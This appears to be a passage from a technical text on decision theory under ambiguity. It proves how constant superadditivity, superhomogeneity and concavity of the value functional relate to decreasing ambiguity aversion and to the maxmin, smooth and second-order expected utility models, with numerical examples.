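The agent's value function is therefore quasiconvex for early coins. For any fixed set of priors, the value of a lottery over acts is linear in the lottery's probabilities, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Akita and Nakamura also describe a model in which the set of priors is chosen to minimise the value instead, and there the agent likes early coins.

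Choices between acts alone cannot reveal an agent's attitudes to a coin tossed before the state is realised or to the timing of the toss. Akita and Nakamura construct an agent who makes the same choices between acts as an expected utility maximiser but differs in both attitudes. Since the functional I describes only choices between acts, its quasiconcavity determines the agent's attitude to a coin tossed after the state is realised, but not to one tossed before.

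## Adding a sure gain: constant additivity and constant superadditivity

Quasiconcavity restricts how an agent values mixtures, but not how the agent's caution changes when every outcome improves. When the odds are known, economists usually assume that people accept a given gamble more readily as they get richer. Someone with $550 who faces an even chance of winning or losing $500 should pay more for insurance than someone with $50,000 who faces the same gamble. In *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, Xue (2012) starts from this example and argues that the same may hold when the odds are unknown.

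The worst-case (maxmin) rule does not allow an agent to mind ambiguity less when better off. *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion* (Xue, 2018) shows this with a choice between two acts. One pays $100 + t in the first state and $t in the second. The other pays $45 + t in both. The agent is risk neutral and believes that the first state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule values the first act at its lowest expected payoff, $40 + t, so the agent takes the sure $45 + t however large t is. Someone who minds ambiguity less when better off might switch to the first act at t = 1,000.

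### The axioms

Acts yield lotteries, not amounts of utility, so we cannot add utility to an act directly, but we can improve a part of the act that doesn't depend on the state. Suppose that after the draw from Ellsberg's unknown urn, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the outcome of a bet f or a sure fallback x. Replacing x with a better fallback y raises utility by the same amount, ½(u(y) − u(x)), in every state.

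Grant and Polak, in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion* (2013), used such replacements to define constant absolute ambiguity aversion. For every act f, all constant acts x, y and z, and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

if αf + (1 − α)x ≽ αz + (1 − α)x, then αf + (1 − α)y ≽ αz + (1 − α)y.

The fallback is the same on both sides of each comparison, and the axiom requires that its quality not affect the choice. Xue's axiom of decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion requires the implication only when y ≽ x. An agent who accepts the ambiguous mixture with a poor fallback must still accept it with a better one, but an agent who rejects it with the poor fallback may switch to accepting it. "Decreasing" here includes "constant", so the second axiom is weaker than the first. Paolo Ghirardato and Marciano Siniscalchi independently proposed an axiom very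 similar to Xue's in 2015.

Suppose again that u($z) = 0.4√z, and let f pay $400 if the ball is black. A coin flip between f and nothing has the profile (0, 4). The square-root agent values it at 1, which is also the utility of a coin flip between $25 and nothing, so the agent is indifferent. If the fallback is $25 instead of nothing in both options, the coin flip with f has the profile (1, 5), and the other option is $25 for sure, with utility 2. The square-root agent values (1, 5) at 2.618 and so now strictly prefers the option with f. This switch is consistent with the decreasing axiom but violates the constant one.

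An experimenter can produce the same kind of shift by adding a winning colour. *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) gives the example of an urn with ten red balls and ten that are yellow or green in an unknown proportion. An agent is indifferent between betting on yellow and winning the same prize with a known probability p. If red also wins, the chance of winning rises by ½ whatever the proportion of yellow, and the constant axiom implies that the agent is indifferent between the new bet and winning the prize with a known probability of p + ½.

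For a maxmin agent who thinks there are between three and seven yellow balls, p rises from 0.15 to 0.65. If the agent instead uses the square-root rule, with equal weight on three and seven yellow balls, and the prize has utility 1, the two bets are worth 0.240 and 0.747, an increase of slightly more than ½.

### From the axiom to constant superadditivity

Under the four basic axioms, an agent satisfies the decreasing axiom exactly when I is constant superadditive:

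I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k for every k ≥ 0.

Xue proved this for utilities that are unbounded in both directions, and Fabbri and colleagues extended the result to utilities with any range.

Suppose first that I is constant superadditive, that y ≽ x, and that the agent weakly prefers αf + (1 − α)x to αz + (1 − α)x. Let φ be the profile of the ambiguous mixture, and let k = (1 − α)(u(y) − u(x)), which is at least 0. The agent's preference means that I(φ) ≥ αu(z) + (1 − α)u(x). Replacing x with y adds k to every entry of φ, so

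I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k ≥ αu(z) + (1 − α)u(x) + k = αu(z) + (1 − α)u(y).

The agent therefore still prefers the ambiguous mixture, as the axiom requires.

For the converse, suppose that the axiom holds and φ is again the profile of αf + (1 − α)x. We need a constant act z that makes the sure mixture exactly as good as the ambiguous one. By monotonicity, I(φ) lies between the values the mixture would have if f always gave its worst consequence or always gave its best. Some lottery z over those two consequences therefore satisfies

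αu(z) + (1 − α)u(x) = I(φ).

The agent is indifferent between αf + (1 − α)x and αz + (1 − α)x, so the axiom implies that αf + (1 − α)y is at least as good as αz + (1 − α)y. The first has value I(φ + k), and the second is constant with utility I(φ) + k, so I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k.

This argument covers every profile and every sure gain if utility has no upper or lower limit. Given φ and k, we can set α = ½ and choose an act f with profile 2φ, a fallback x with utility 0 and a fallback y with utility 2k. If utilities are bounded, 2φ or 2k may be out of range. Suppose utilities run from −4 to 4 and we want to add 2 to the profile (−3, 1). With x at utility 0, f must have the profile (−3, 1)/α, and −3/α is at least −4 only if α is at least ¾. The fallback's weight is then at most ¼, so even the best fallback, with utility 4, adds at most 1.

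Fabbri and colleagues solve this problem by chaining small shifts. With α = ¾, the argument applies to the move from (−3, 1) to (−2, 2) and again to the move from (−2, 2) to (−1, 3), so each move raises I by at least 1. Adding the two inequalities gives I(−1, 3) ≥ I(−3, 1) + 2. In general, we divide k into n equal parts, with n large enough that the argument applies to each part, and add the n inequalities.

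We could also do this example in one step by moving x away from 0. If x has utility −3, y has utility 3, f has the profile (−3, 3) and α = ⅔, then the two mixtures are (−3, 1) and (−1, 3). We need the chain only because the proof keeps x fixed.

The constant axiom applies whether y is better or worse than x, so it gives the inequality in both directions, and I(φ + k) = I(φ) + k. This property is constant additivity. Any constant additive rule can be written in the form that Grant and Polak call mean-dispersion:

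I(φ) = μ − ρ(d),

where μ is the expected utility of φ under some fixed prior, d lists the deviations of φ from μ in each state, and ρ(d) is the amount the agent subtracts for that dispersion. If utilities are unbounded, this follows in one line. Since φ = μ + d, constant additivity gives I(φ) = μ + I(d), and we set ρ(d) = −I(d). A sure gain raises μ but leaves d unchanged, so the agent subtracts the same amount as before.

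### Three rules compared

The exponential rule I(φ) = −log E[exp(−φ)] is second-order expected utility with h(t) = −exp(−t). Adding k to every utility multiplies E[exp(−φ)] by exp(−k), so I(φ) rises by exactly k. The table compares this rule with two others, and all three put equal weights on the two states.

| Rule | I(0, 4) | I(1, 5) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, −log E[exp(−φ)] | 0.675 | 1.675 | 1 |
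| Second-order, h(t) = √t | 1 | 2.618 | 1.618 |
| Second-order, h(t) = t + √t | 1.697 | 2.912 | 1.215 |

For the last row, the average of h(0) = 0 and h(4) = 6 is 3, and solving t + √t = 3 gives t = 1.697. The same steps for (1, 5) give an average of 4.618 and a value of 2.912.

An expected utility maximiser with equal weights would value the two profiles at 2 and 3. The ambiguity premium is the amount by which an agent's valuation falls short of these values. It is 1.325 for both profiles for the exponential agent, but drops from 1 to 0.382 for the square-root agent and from 0.303 to 0.088 for the third agent. Constant superadditivity means that a sure gain never increases the ambiguity premium.

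A falling premium can reverse a choice between two bets. In another example of Xue's, an urn holds 33 red balls and 67 that are black or white. A bet on either red or black pays $100 + t if that colour comes out and $t otherwise. Suppose the agent is risk neutral, measures utility in dollars, and gives equal weight to two possibilities, that the urn has no black balls or that it has 67. The bet on red is worth 33 + t. The bet on black has an expected payoff of t or 67 + t, which averages 33.5 + t, so the agent prefers it only if its ambiguity premium is below $0.50. At t = 0 the square-root rule values the bet on black at 16.75, so the agent bets on red. Once t exceeds about 528, the premium is below $0.50 and the agent bets on black. An agent with a constant additive I never switches, because t adds the same amount to the value of both bets.

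### Why decreasing risk aversion of h is enough

In the theory of risk, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of a utility function measures how averse someone is to small gambles at each level of wealth. The coefficient of h is A(t) = −h″(t)/h′(t), and h has decreasing absolute risk aversion if A never rises with t. In general, second-order expected utility is constant superadditive whenever h has this property. For the exponential function, A is always 1. For the square root it is 1/(2t), and for t + √t it is 1/(4t√t + 2t), and both fall as t rises.

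The proof treats adding a sure gain k as replacing an agent who uses h with one who uses g, where g(t) = h(t + k). Let c = I(φ + k) − k. Then E[g(φ)] = E[h(φ + k)] = h(c + k) = g(c), so c is the sure equivalent of the profile φ for the agent who uses g. The coefficient of g at t is A(t + k), which is no higher than A(t), so this agent is no more averse to variation across states than the agent who uses h.

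To turn this into an inequality, write h as a transformation of g, h(t) = T(g(t)). The slope of T at g(t) is h′(t)/g′(t). The logarithm of that ratio has the derivative A(t + k) − A(t), which is never positive, so T is concave. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[h(φ)] = E[T(g(φ))] ≤ T(E[g(φ)]) = T(g(c)) = h(c).

Applying h⁻¹ to both ends gives I(φ) ≤ c = I(φ + k) − k, which is constant superadditivity.

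The condition is also necessary for the property to hold for every prior q. For a small bet centred on utility m, the ambiguity premium is approximately A(m)/2 times the variance of the bet. If A were higher at m + k than at m, a small enough bet would carry a larger premium after a sure gain of k.

The same reasoning covers the smooth ambiguity model, which applies h to the expected utility under each candidate prior, because a sure gain of k raises each of these expected utilities by k. Xue proves that, for a concave h, agents who use this model satisfy the decreasing axiom for every weighting of the candidate priors if and only if h has decreasing absolute risk aversion. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, had already derived the exponential form of h as the case of constant ambiguity aversion. If A(t) always equals some number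 a > 0, then h″ = −ah′, and the solutions are −exp(−at)/a and its positive affine transformations. Klibanoff and colleagues see being able to reuse economists' tools for risk in this way as an advantage of their model.

### Which priors count at a higher baseline

If the agent also satisfies Schmeidler's axiom, we can describe the effect of a sure gain in terms of priors. Recall that G(t, p) is the highest value that a profile can have if its expected utility under p is at most t, and that the excess of G over t measures how far the agent discounts p. Adding a sure gain k to a profile φ raises its expected utility by k and, by constant superadditivity, raises its value I(φ) by at least k. So G(t + k, p) ≥ G(t, p) + k, provided that utilities have no upper limit. The excess therefore never shrinks as t rises, and the agent discounts pessimistic priors at least as heavily when better off. For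 the square-root rule, the excess is t × (1/(4p(1 − p)) − 1), which grows in proportion to t at every prior except ½.

Xue proves that, when utilities are unbounded in both directions, the decreasing axiom is also equivalent to two other descriptions. In one, the agent has a fixed set of priors and values an act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities over that set. The weight on the lowest depends on the act and never increases as the act's baseline utility rises. In the other, the agent values an act at its lowest expected utility over all priors within a certain distance of a trusted set, and this distance never increases as the baseline utility rises. Each description also restricts how the weight or distance behaves at extreme utilities.

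The square-root rule does not allow negative utilities, so this theorem does not apply to it, but the rule's values follow the same pattern. In the next table, the fixed set contains all priors, so the lowest and highest expected utilities are the two entries of the profile.

| Profile | Value | Weight on the worst case | Minimising prior's probability of the worse state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 (approached, not attained) |
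| (1, 5) | 2.618 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| (5, 9) | 6.854 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| (100, 104) | 101.990 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

By the last row, the agent is almost an expected utility maximiser with equal weights. In every row, the exponential agent's weight on the worst case is 0.83 and the minimising prior's probability is 0.98.

### Stronger conditions

Superadditivity requires I(φ + ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ) even when both profiles are uncertain. It implies constant superadditivity, because we can take ψ to be the sure level k, and I(k) = k. The converse fails because the exponential rule is constant additive but values (0, 8) at 0.693, less than twice its value for (0, 4). Doubling an ambiguous bet doubles the agent's exposure to the unknown odds, whereas adding a sure gain leaves that exposure unchanged.

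Robert Chambers, Simon Grant, Ben Polak and John Quiggin strengthened the decreasing axiom in another way. Xue's version compares an ambiguous act only with a constant act, but theirs also compares it with any partly hedged version of itself, λf + (1 − λ)x. Xue shows that the added comparison makes no difference in the constant case, because a sure gain adds exactly k to the value of both acts. In the decreasing case each act gains at least k, but constant superadditivity doesn't determine which gains more.

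### When a sure gain is worth less

Constant subadditivity reverses the inequality, so that I(φ + k) ≤ I(φ) + k. The matching axiom, increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, requires that an agent who prefers the ambiguous mixture still prefers it when the fallback gets worse. For example, let utilities run from 0 to 10 and let h(t) = −(10 − t)². Its coefficient, 1/(10 − t), rises with t. With equal weights, this agent values (0, 4) at 1.754 and (1, 5) at 2.720, so a sure gain of 1 adds only 0.966 and the ambiguity premium grows from 0.246 to 0.280.

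An agent who likes ambiguity can still have increasing ambiguity aversion, if that liking fades as the agent becomes better off. For example, the ambiguity-seeking agent with h(t) = t² is also constant subadditive. This agent values (0, 4) at 2.828 and (1, 5) at 3.606, which exceed the expected utilities by 0.828 and 0.606.

The four basic axioms allow constant subadditivity, since monotonicity requires only that a sure gain not lower the value of an act. Theorists rarely assume it for ambiguity-averse agents because it implies that people become more cautious about the same unknown odds as their position improves. Economists have long found the corresponding assumption about risk implausible, and a standard objection to quadratic utility functions is that they imply it. Applied work also uses the opposite assumption, that caution falls as people's position improves, for instance to explain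 precautionary saving, and the choices of Baillon and Placido's subjects suggest this pattern in aggregate. The main alternative to constant superadditivity is therefore constant additivity, which most of the established models imply.

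## Scaling toward the worst outcome: positive homogeneity and superhomogeneity

A sure gain raises an act's utility by the same amount in every state. We can also scale an act's utility proportionally, by changing the chance that the act pays at all. Suppose a bet on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn counts only if a fair coin lands heads, and tails gives the agent the worst available outcome. The proportion of black balls is as uncertain as before, but it affects the agent's expected utility only half as much.

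We normalize the utility of the worst outcome, x_*, to 0. Because u is affine, the mixture γf + (1 − γ)x_* gives utility γu(f(s)) in each state s, so if f has the profile φ, the mixture has the profile γφ. For example, a fair coin flip between f and x_* (γ = 1/2) turns (0, 4) into (0, 2). Scaling down never takes a profile outside the available range of utilities, so the proofs below don't need the chain of small steps we used for sure gains.

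### Two axioms

The simplest assumption is that the coin makes no difference to how acts compare. Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, call this worst independence:

if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)x_* ~ αg + (1 − α)x_* for every weight α strictly between 0 and 1.

This is full independence restricted to mixtures with one particular act. Under the four basic axioms, it holds exactly when I is positively homogeneous, meaning that I(γφ) = γI(φ) for every γ between 0 and 1. To see why, let g be a constant act as good as f, with utility I(φ). The two mixtures have values I(αφ) and αI(φ), which the axiom makes equal. Conversely, if I is positively homogeneous and I(φ) = I(ψ), then I(αφ) = αI(φ) = αI(ψ) = I(αψ).

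Chateauneuf and Faro wanted to keep independence for the worst outcome while dropping it for better ones. In their example, an agent is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2). Mixing each half and half with (2, 2) gives (1.5, 3) and (2, 2), and the agent might strictly prefer (1.5, 3), because the sure part raises the payoff in the bad state. Mixing with the worst outcome, 0, offers no such protection, so the agent should remain indifferent between the results, (0.5, 2) and (1, 1). The square-root agent behaves this way, valuing (1, 4) at 2.25 and (0.5, 2) at half as much, 1.125. But mixing (1, 4) half and half with a sure 2.25 gives (1.625, 3.125), which the agent values more highly, at 2.31.

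Fabbri and colleagues weaken worst independence to an axiom of decreasing relative ambiguity aversion. For every act f, every constant act y, and all weights α ≤ β strictly between 0 and 1,

if αf + (1 − α)x_* ≽ αy + (1 − α)x_*, then βf + (1 − β)x_* ≽ βy + (1 − β)x_*.

An agent who chooses the ambiguous act over the sure one when both have a small chance of counting must still choose it when that chance is larger. An agent who rejects the ambiguous act when the chance is small may switch to accepting it as the chance grows. If we require a preference for the ambiguous act to persist whether the chance rises or falls, we get constant relative ambiguity aversion, which is equivalent to worst independence under the basic axioms.

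### From the axiom to superhomogeneity

The decreasing axiom holds exactly when the ratio

r(γ) = I(γφ)/γ

never falls as γ rises from 0 to 1, for every profile φ. Let φ be the profile of f and let k = u(y). The agent weakly prefers αf + (1 − α)x_* to αy + (1 − α)x_* when I(αφ) ≥ αk, which is the same as r(α) ≥ k. In these terms, the axiom requires that r(β) ≥ k whenever r(α) ≥ k and β ≥ α. If r never falls, this is immediate.

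For the other direction, we choose y so that k = r(α). Such a y exists because, by monotonicity, r(α) lies between the lowest and highest entries of φ. The agent is indifferent at weight α, so the axiom gives r(β) ≥ r(α) for every β between α and 1. Continuity extends this to β = 1.

Comparing r(γ) with r(1) gives

I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ) for every γ between 0 and 1,

which is positive superhomogeneity. This inequality also implies that r never falls. If α < β, we apply it to the profile βφ with the factor α/β, which gives I(αφ) ≤ (α/β)I(βφ), and then divide both sides by α.

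For quasiconcave preferences, the dual function G(t, p) is the highest value available on a budget of t at the prices p. If utilities run from 0 upward without limit, a budget of γt buys exactly the profiles that a budget of t buys, scaled by γ. Positive homogeneity therefore gives G(t, p) = t × G(1, p), as in the square-root formula t/(4p(1 − p)). Chateauneuf and Faro's decision rule, which weights priors by the agent's confidence in them, uses this form. Under superhomogeneity, the ratio G(t, p)/t can rise with t, so the agent may discount pessimistic priors more heavily when the stakes are larger.

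### Three rules at half scale

The next table shows three second-order rules applied to the bet on black and to the same bet at half scale. All three rules put equal weights on the two states.

| Rule | I(0, 4) | I(0, 2) | Half of I(0, 4) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(t) = √t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Homogeneous |
| h(t) = t + √t | 1.697 | 0.808 | 0.849 | Superhomogeneous |
| Exponential | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.337 | Subhomogeneous |

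These differences can reverse choices. Suppose the agent with h(t) = t + √t can either bet on black, with utility 1.697, or take a lottery with a known 41.25% chance of the same $100, with utility 1.65. The agent bets on black. If a coin toss can cancel either option, the bet's utility falls to 0.808 and the lottery's to 0.825, so the agent takes the lottery. The decreasing axiom allows this reversal but rules out the opposite one, which the exponential agent can make. If the lottery has a known 22.5% chance of $100, that agent prefers the lottery (0.9) to the bet (0.675), but prefers the bet (0.566) to the lottery (0.45) once a coin toss can cancel either.

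If we divide the value of a bet by the utility of its prize, we get the known probability of winning that prize which the agent considers as good as the bet. For an expected utility maximiser who gives winning and losing equal weight, this probability is 50% whatever the prize.

| Rule | (0, 0.04) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(t) = √t | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| h(t) = t + √t | 29% | 40% | 42% | 49% |
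| Exponential | 49.5% | 28% | 17% | 0.2% |

The agent in the second row is proportionally most cautious when the stakes are small. The exponential agent is almost neutral to ambiguity at very small stakes, but at the largest stakes would trade the bet for a known chance of 1 in 500.

### Relative risk aversion of h

For sure gains, the relevant measure was the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of h, A(t) = −h″(t)/h′(t). For scaling, it is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, R(t) = tA(t). For the square root, R is constant at ½. For t + √t, R is 1/(4√t + 2), which falls from ½ toward 0 as t rises. For the exponential function, R is t. Second-order expected utility is positively superhomogeneous if R never rises, a property known as decreasing relative risk aversion.

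The proof treats scaling as a change of agent, as the proof for sure gains did. Fix γ between 0 and 1, let g(t) = h(γt), and let c = I(γφ)/γ. Then

E[g(φ)] = E[h(γφ)] = h(γc) = g(c),

so c is the sure equivalent of φ for an agent who uses g. The relative coefficient of g at t is R(γt), which is at least R(t) because γt is smaller than t. The agent who uses g is therefore at least as averse to variation across states as the agent who uses h, and Jensen's inequality gives c ≤ I(φ). Multiplying by γ gives I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ).

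The condition is also necessary for the property to hold for every prior q, as small bets show. If a bet varies by a small percentage around the utility m, its ambiguity premium as a share of m is approximately R(m)/2 times the variance of the percentage changes. If R were lower at γm than at m, scaling the bet down by γ would shrink the premium proportionally more than the bet, so I(γφ) would exceed γI(φ).

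Positive homogeneity for every q requires R to be a constant ρ. Then h″/h′ = −ρ/t, so h is a power function or, if ρ = 1, the logarithm. The ambiguity-seeking rule with h(t) = t² belongs to this family, with ρ = −1. It gives (0, 4) the value 2.83 and (0, 2) the value 1.41. If ρ is 1 or more, h falls without limit as t approaches 0. An agent with such an h would consider any act that might yield the worst outcome no better than getting that outcome for sure, so theorists who use these functions usually keep all utilities strictly above 0.

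Since A(t) = R(t)/t, a concave h with decreasing relative risk aversion also has decreasing absolute risk aversion. The converse fails because the exponential function has constant A but rising R. Within second-order expected utility, the relative condition is therefore stronger for an ambiguity-averse agent.

Superhomogeneity also conflicts with the common assumption that I is concave. If I is concave, then I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ) + (1 − γ)I(0) = γI(φ), so I is subhomogeneous. The agent with h(t) = t + √t satisfies Schmeidler's axiom because h is concave, but the agent's value function is quasiconcave but not concave.

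Economists have a settled presumption about absolute attitudes but not about relative ones. When the odds are known, Kenneth Arrow suggested, relative risk aversion rises with wealth. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2017), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion*, describe this as the common view and the common finding, but cite several exceptions. For example, a study of contestants on *Deal or No Deal* found rising relative risk aversion among Dutch players but roughly constant relative risk aversion among Americans. Under ambiguity, the aggregate choices of Baillon and Placido's subjects point toward decreasing relative aversion. Aggregation alone can produce this pattern. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hara and coauthors that, when consumers who share uncertainty all have constant relative ambiguity aversion, the representative consumer who stands for the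 whole economy has decreasing relative ambiguity aversion.

### The smooth ambiguity model

The same condition on h governs scaling in the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues. In this model the agent considers several priors and gives each a weight μ(p), which reflects how likely the agent thinks it is to be the right one. The value of a profile is

I(φ) = h⁻¹(Σ μ(p) h(∫φ dp)),

where the sum runs over the candidate priors. This applies the second-order formula to the act's expected utilities under the candidate priors instead of to its utilities in the separate states. Second-order expected utility is the special case in which each candidate prior is certain of a single state. If h is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility under the weighted average of the priors.

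Klibanoff and colleagues derive the model from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility over lotteries with known odds, using a utility function u for money. Second, the agent also maximises expected utility over bets on which prior is right, using the weights μ and a possibly different utility function v. Third, the agent treats an ambiguous act as a bet on which prior is right. Under each prior, this bet pays the sure sum that the act would be worth if that prior were known to be right.

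These assumptions give h = v ∘ u⁻¹, so h is concave when the agent is more averse to uncertainty about the right prior than to risk with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of mean-preserving spreads in an act's expected utilities, and prove that an agent is ambiguity averse exactly when h is concave.

Klibanoff and colleagues argue that a bet on which prior is right can be replaced by a bet on an observable event, as long as the agent would adopt a particular prior on learning that the event had occurred. This is their reply to the possible objection that a bet on priors can't be paid out because the right prior is never observed. Their example is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, and who would follow a given expert's estimate on learning that this expert was the best informed.

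Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of success at 30% and 70%, and success has utility 4 and failure 0. The venture's expected utility is 1.2 according to one expert and 2.8 according to the other. The square-root rule values the venture at 1.917. If a fair coin decides whether the venture goes ahead, and cancelling it is as bad as failure, both expected utilities halve, and the square-root value also halves, to 0.958. The value falls from 1.978 to 0.986, slightly less than half, under the rule with h(t) = t + √t, and from 1.709 to 0.922, more than half, under the exponential rule.

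Scaling a profile by γ multiplies its expected utility under every prior by γ, so the earlier proof still works with the list of expected utilities in place of the list of utilities. When utilities can take any value above 0, results of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imply that I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ) for every choice of the weights μ if and only if h has decreasing relative risk aversion. These results don't require h to be concave, so they also cover ambiguity-seeking agents.

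### Which outcome has utility zero

The scaling properties depend on where we put the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. If we add 5 to all of the square-root agent's utilities, the functional becomes I(φ − 5) + 5. It assigns 11.85 to (10, 14) and 5.5 to (5, 7), which is less than half as much. The agent's choices are unchanged, but the functional representing them is now strictly superhomogeneous instead of homogeneous. On the new scale, however, halving (10, 14) no longer corresponds to mixing it with an available outcome, because no outcome has utility 0.

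Chateauneuf and Faro avoid this problem by fixing the worst outcome at 0, which leaves only the unit of utility free. Constant superadditivity does not need such a convention, because it holds on every scale if it holds on one.

The scaling properties therefore concern only mixtures with the worst outcome. For the square-root agent, mixing (0, 4) half and half with the worst outcome gives a value of 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Mixing it with a constant act of utility 5 gives (2.5, 4.5), which has a value of 3.43, more than 3, the average of 1 and 5. Fabbri and colleagues restrict their axiom to the worst outcome for this reason, whereas an earlier axiom of Xue's also covered mixtures with other constant acts.

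The restriction to mixtures with the worst outcome matters, because the agent with h(t) = t + √t satisfies the restricted axiom but would violate the same axiom for mixtures with the better outcome 5. The equal mixture of (0, 4) and 5 is (2.5, 4.5). The agent values (0, 4) at 1.70 and the mixture at 3.48, which is more than 3.35, the average of 1.70 and 5.

The worst outcome also depends on which outcomes the modeller includes. Suppose we remove every consequence with a utility below 1 on the original scale. The square-root agent values (1, 5) at 2.618. Mixing it half and half with the new worst outcome gives (1, 3), which the agent values at 1.866, more than 1.809, the average of 2.618 and 1. By the definition above, the agent now has increasing relative ambiguity aversion, although none of its preferences have changed.

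For smooth ambiguity preferences with a concave h and utilities from 1 upward, Fabbri and colleagues prove that I is positively superhomogeneous for every μ exactly when h has decreasing relative risk aversion. They then present this result as an equivalence with their axiom. But the worst outcome in that setting has utility 1, and the square-root agent violates the axiom there even though R is constant, which counts as decreasing. The equivalence does hold if utilities start at 0 and h is continuous at 0, because both halves of the earlier argument for second-order expected utility then apply.

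### Two meanings of "super"

Authors also use the prefix "super" for opposite inequalities. For a factor γ between 0 and 1, Fabbri and colleagues call I positively superhomogeneous when I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ). Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on wealth effects, use the same term when I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ). The exponential agent is therefore subhomogeneous under the first definition and superhomogeneous under the second.

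Each usage has a rationale. For factors λ above 1, Fabbri and colleagues' inequality becomes I(λφ) ≥ λI(φ), so doubling a profile at least doubles its value, as superadditivity also requires. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use "super" for I(λφ) ≥ λI(φ) with λ between 0 and 1, which every concave functional with I(0) = 0 satisfies.

Their zero can also lie at the upper end of the utility scale. They study scaling caused by changes in wealth, and for some risk-averse agents they use a utility function with only negative values, so shrinking a profile toward 0 makes every outcome better. Both papers also describe I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ) as convexity at zero. This name avoids the conflict over "super", but the reader still has to check which outcome, if any, has utility 0.

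## How the properties combine: maxmin, variational and confidence preferences

An agent who likes to hedge does not always have a concave value function, as the rule with h(t) = t + √t showed. Concavity would require

I(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) ≥ αI(φ) + (1 − α)I(ψ),

so that a mixture is worth at least the average of what its components are worth. Quasiconcavity compares the mixture only with the worse component. Adding constant additivity or positive homogeneity closes the gap. The first gives the variational rules, the second gives the confidence rules, and the two together give the maxmin rule.

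### Shifting and rescaling until the agent is indifferent

Suppose that I is quasiconcave and constant additive, and that utilities are unbounded in both directions. Take two profiles with I(φ) ≥ I(ψ), and let k = I(φ) − I(ψ). The shifted profile ψ + k is exactly as good as φ, so a mixture of the two is worth at least I(φ):

I(αφ + (1 − α)(ψ + k)) ≥ I(φ).

The profile on the left is the original mixture plus a sure gain of (1 − α)k, so its value is I(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) + (1 − α)k. Subtracting (1 − α)k from both sides gives I(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) ≥ αI(φ) + (1 − α)I(ψ), so I is concave.

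The proof needs both halves of constant additivity. The shift must raise the value of ψ by at least k, and removing (1 − α)k from the mixture must lower its value by at most (1 − α)k. Constant superadditivity guarantees only the first, which is why the agent with h(t) = t + √t can satisfy it without having a concave I.

For scaling, let utilities run from 0 upward without limit, and suppose that I is quasiconcave and positively superhomogeneous. Let a = I(φ) and b = I(ψ), both above 0. If we stretch φ by the factor (a + b)/a and ψ by the factor (a + b)/b, each stretched profile is worth at least a + b. The sum φ + ψ is a mixture of the stretched profiles, with weights a/(a + b) and b/(a + b), so quasiconcavity gives

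I(φ + ψ) ≥ a + b = I(φ) + I(ψ).

If a or b is 0, the inequality follows from monotonicity. I is therefore superadditive, so the agent values the sum of two acts at least as highly as the total of their separate values. For the square-root agent, the bets (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 1 each, and their sum, (4, 4), is worth 4.

Setting ψ equal to a sure level k gives I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k. So an agent who likes to hedge and has decreasing relative ambiguity aversion also has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion. We saw this for second-order expected utility, where it came from the Arrow–Pratt coefficients of h. The argument here applies to every quasiconcave rule on this utility scale.

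Concavity, superadditivity and positive homogeneity are also linked, in that any two of them imply the third.

- If I is homogeneous and superadditive, then I(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) ≥ I(αφ) + I((1 − α)ψ) = αI(φ) + (1 − α)I(ψ), which is concavity.
- If I is homogeneous and concave, then I(φ + ψ) = 2I(½φ + ½ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ).
- If I is superadditive and concave, then for every whole number n the first property gives I(nφ) ≥ nI(φ) and the second gives I(nφ) ≤ nI(φ). Equality for whole numbers extends to fractions, and by continuity to all positive factors.

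The square-root rule has all three properties. The exponential rule is only concave, and the rule with h(t) = t + √t is only superadditive.

### Certainty independence and the maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), put the shifts and the scaling into a single axiom, certainty independence. For all acts f and g, every constant act x and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

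f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)x ≽ αg + (1 − α)x.

Certainty independence is the independence axiom with the third act restricted to constant acts. Mixing with a constant act changes the scale and level of an act's utility profile but provides no hedge against ambiguity, so an agent who dislikes ambiguity can accept the axiom and still prefer to bet on the urn with known odds.

To translate the axiom into a property of I, replace f by its sure equivalent. The mixture of f with x must then be as good as the same mixture of the sure equivalent with x, so

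I(αφ + (1 − α)k) = αI(φ) + (1 − α)k.

Setting k = 0 gives positive homogeneity. Setting α = ½ and applying the equation to 2φ and 2k gives I(φ + k) = ½I(2φ) + k = I(φ) + k, which is constant additivity. Conversely, these two properties together give the equation.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is that an agent satisfies certainty independence, Schmeidler's axiom and the usual ordering, continuity and monotonicity conditions if and only if

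I(φ) = min over p in C of ∫φ dp

for some nonempty, closed and convex set C of priors. This is the maxmin rule.

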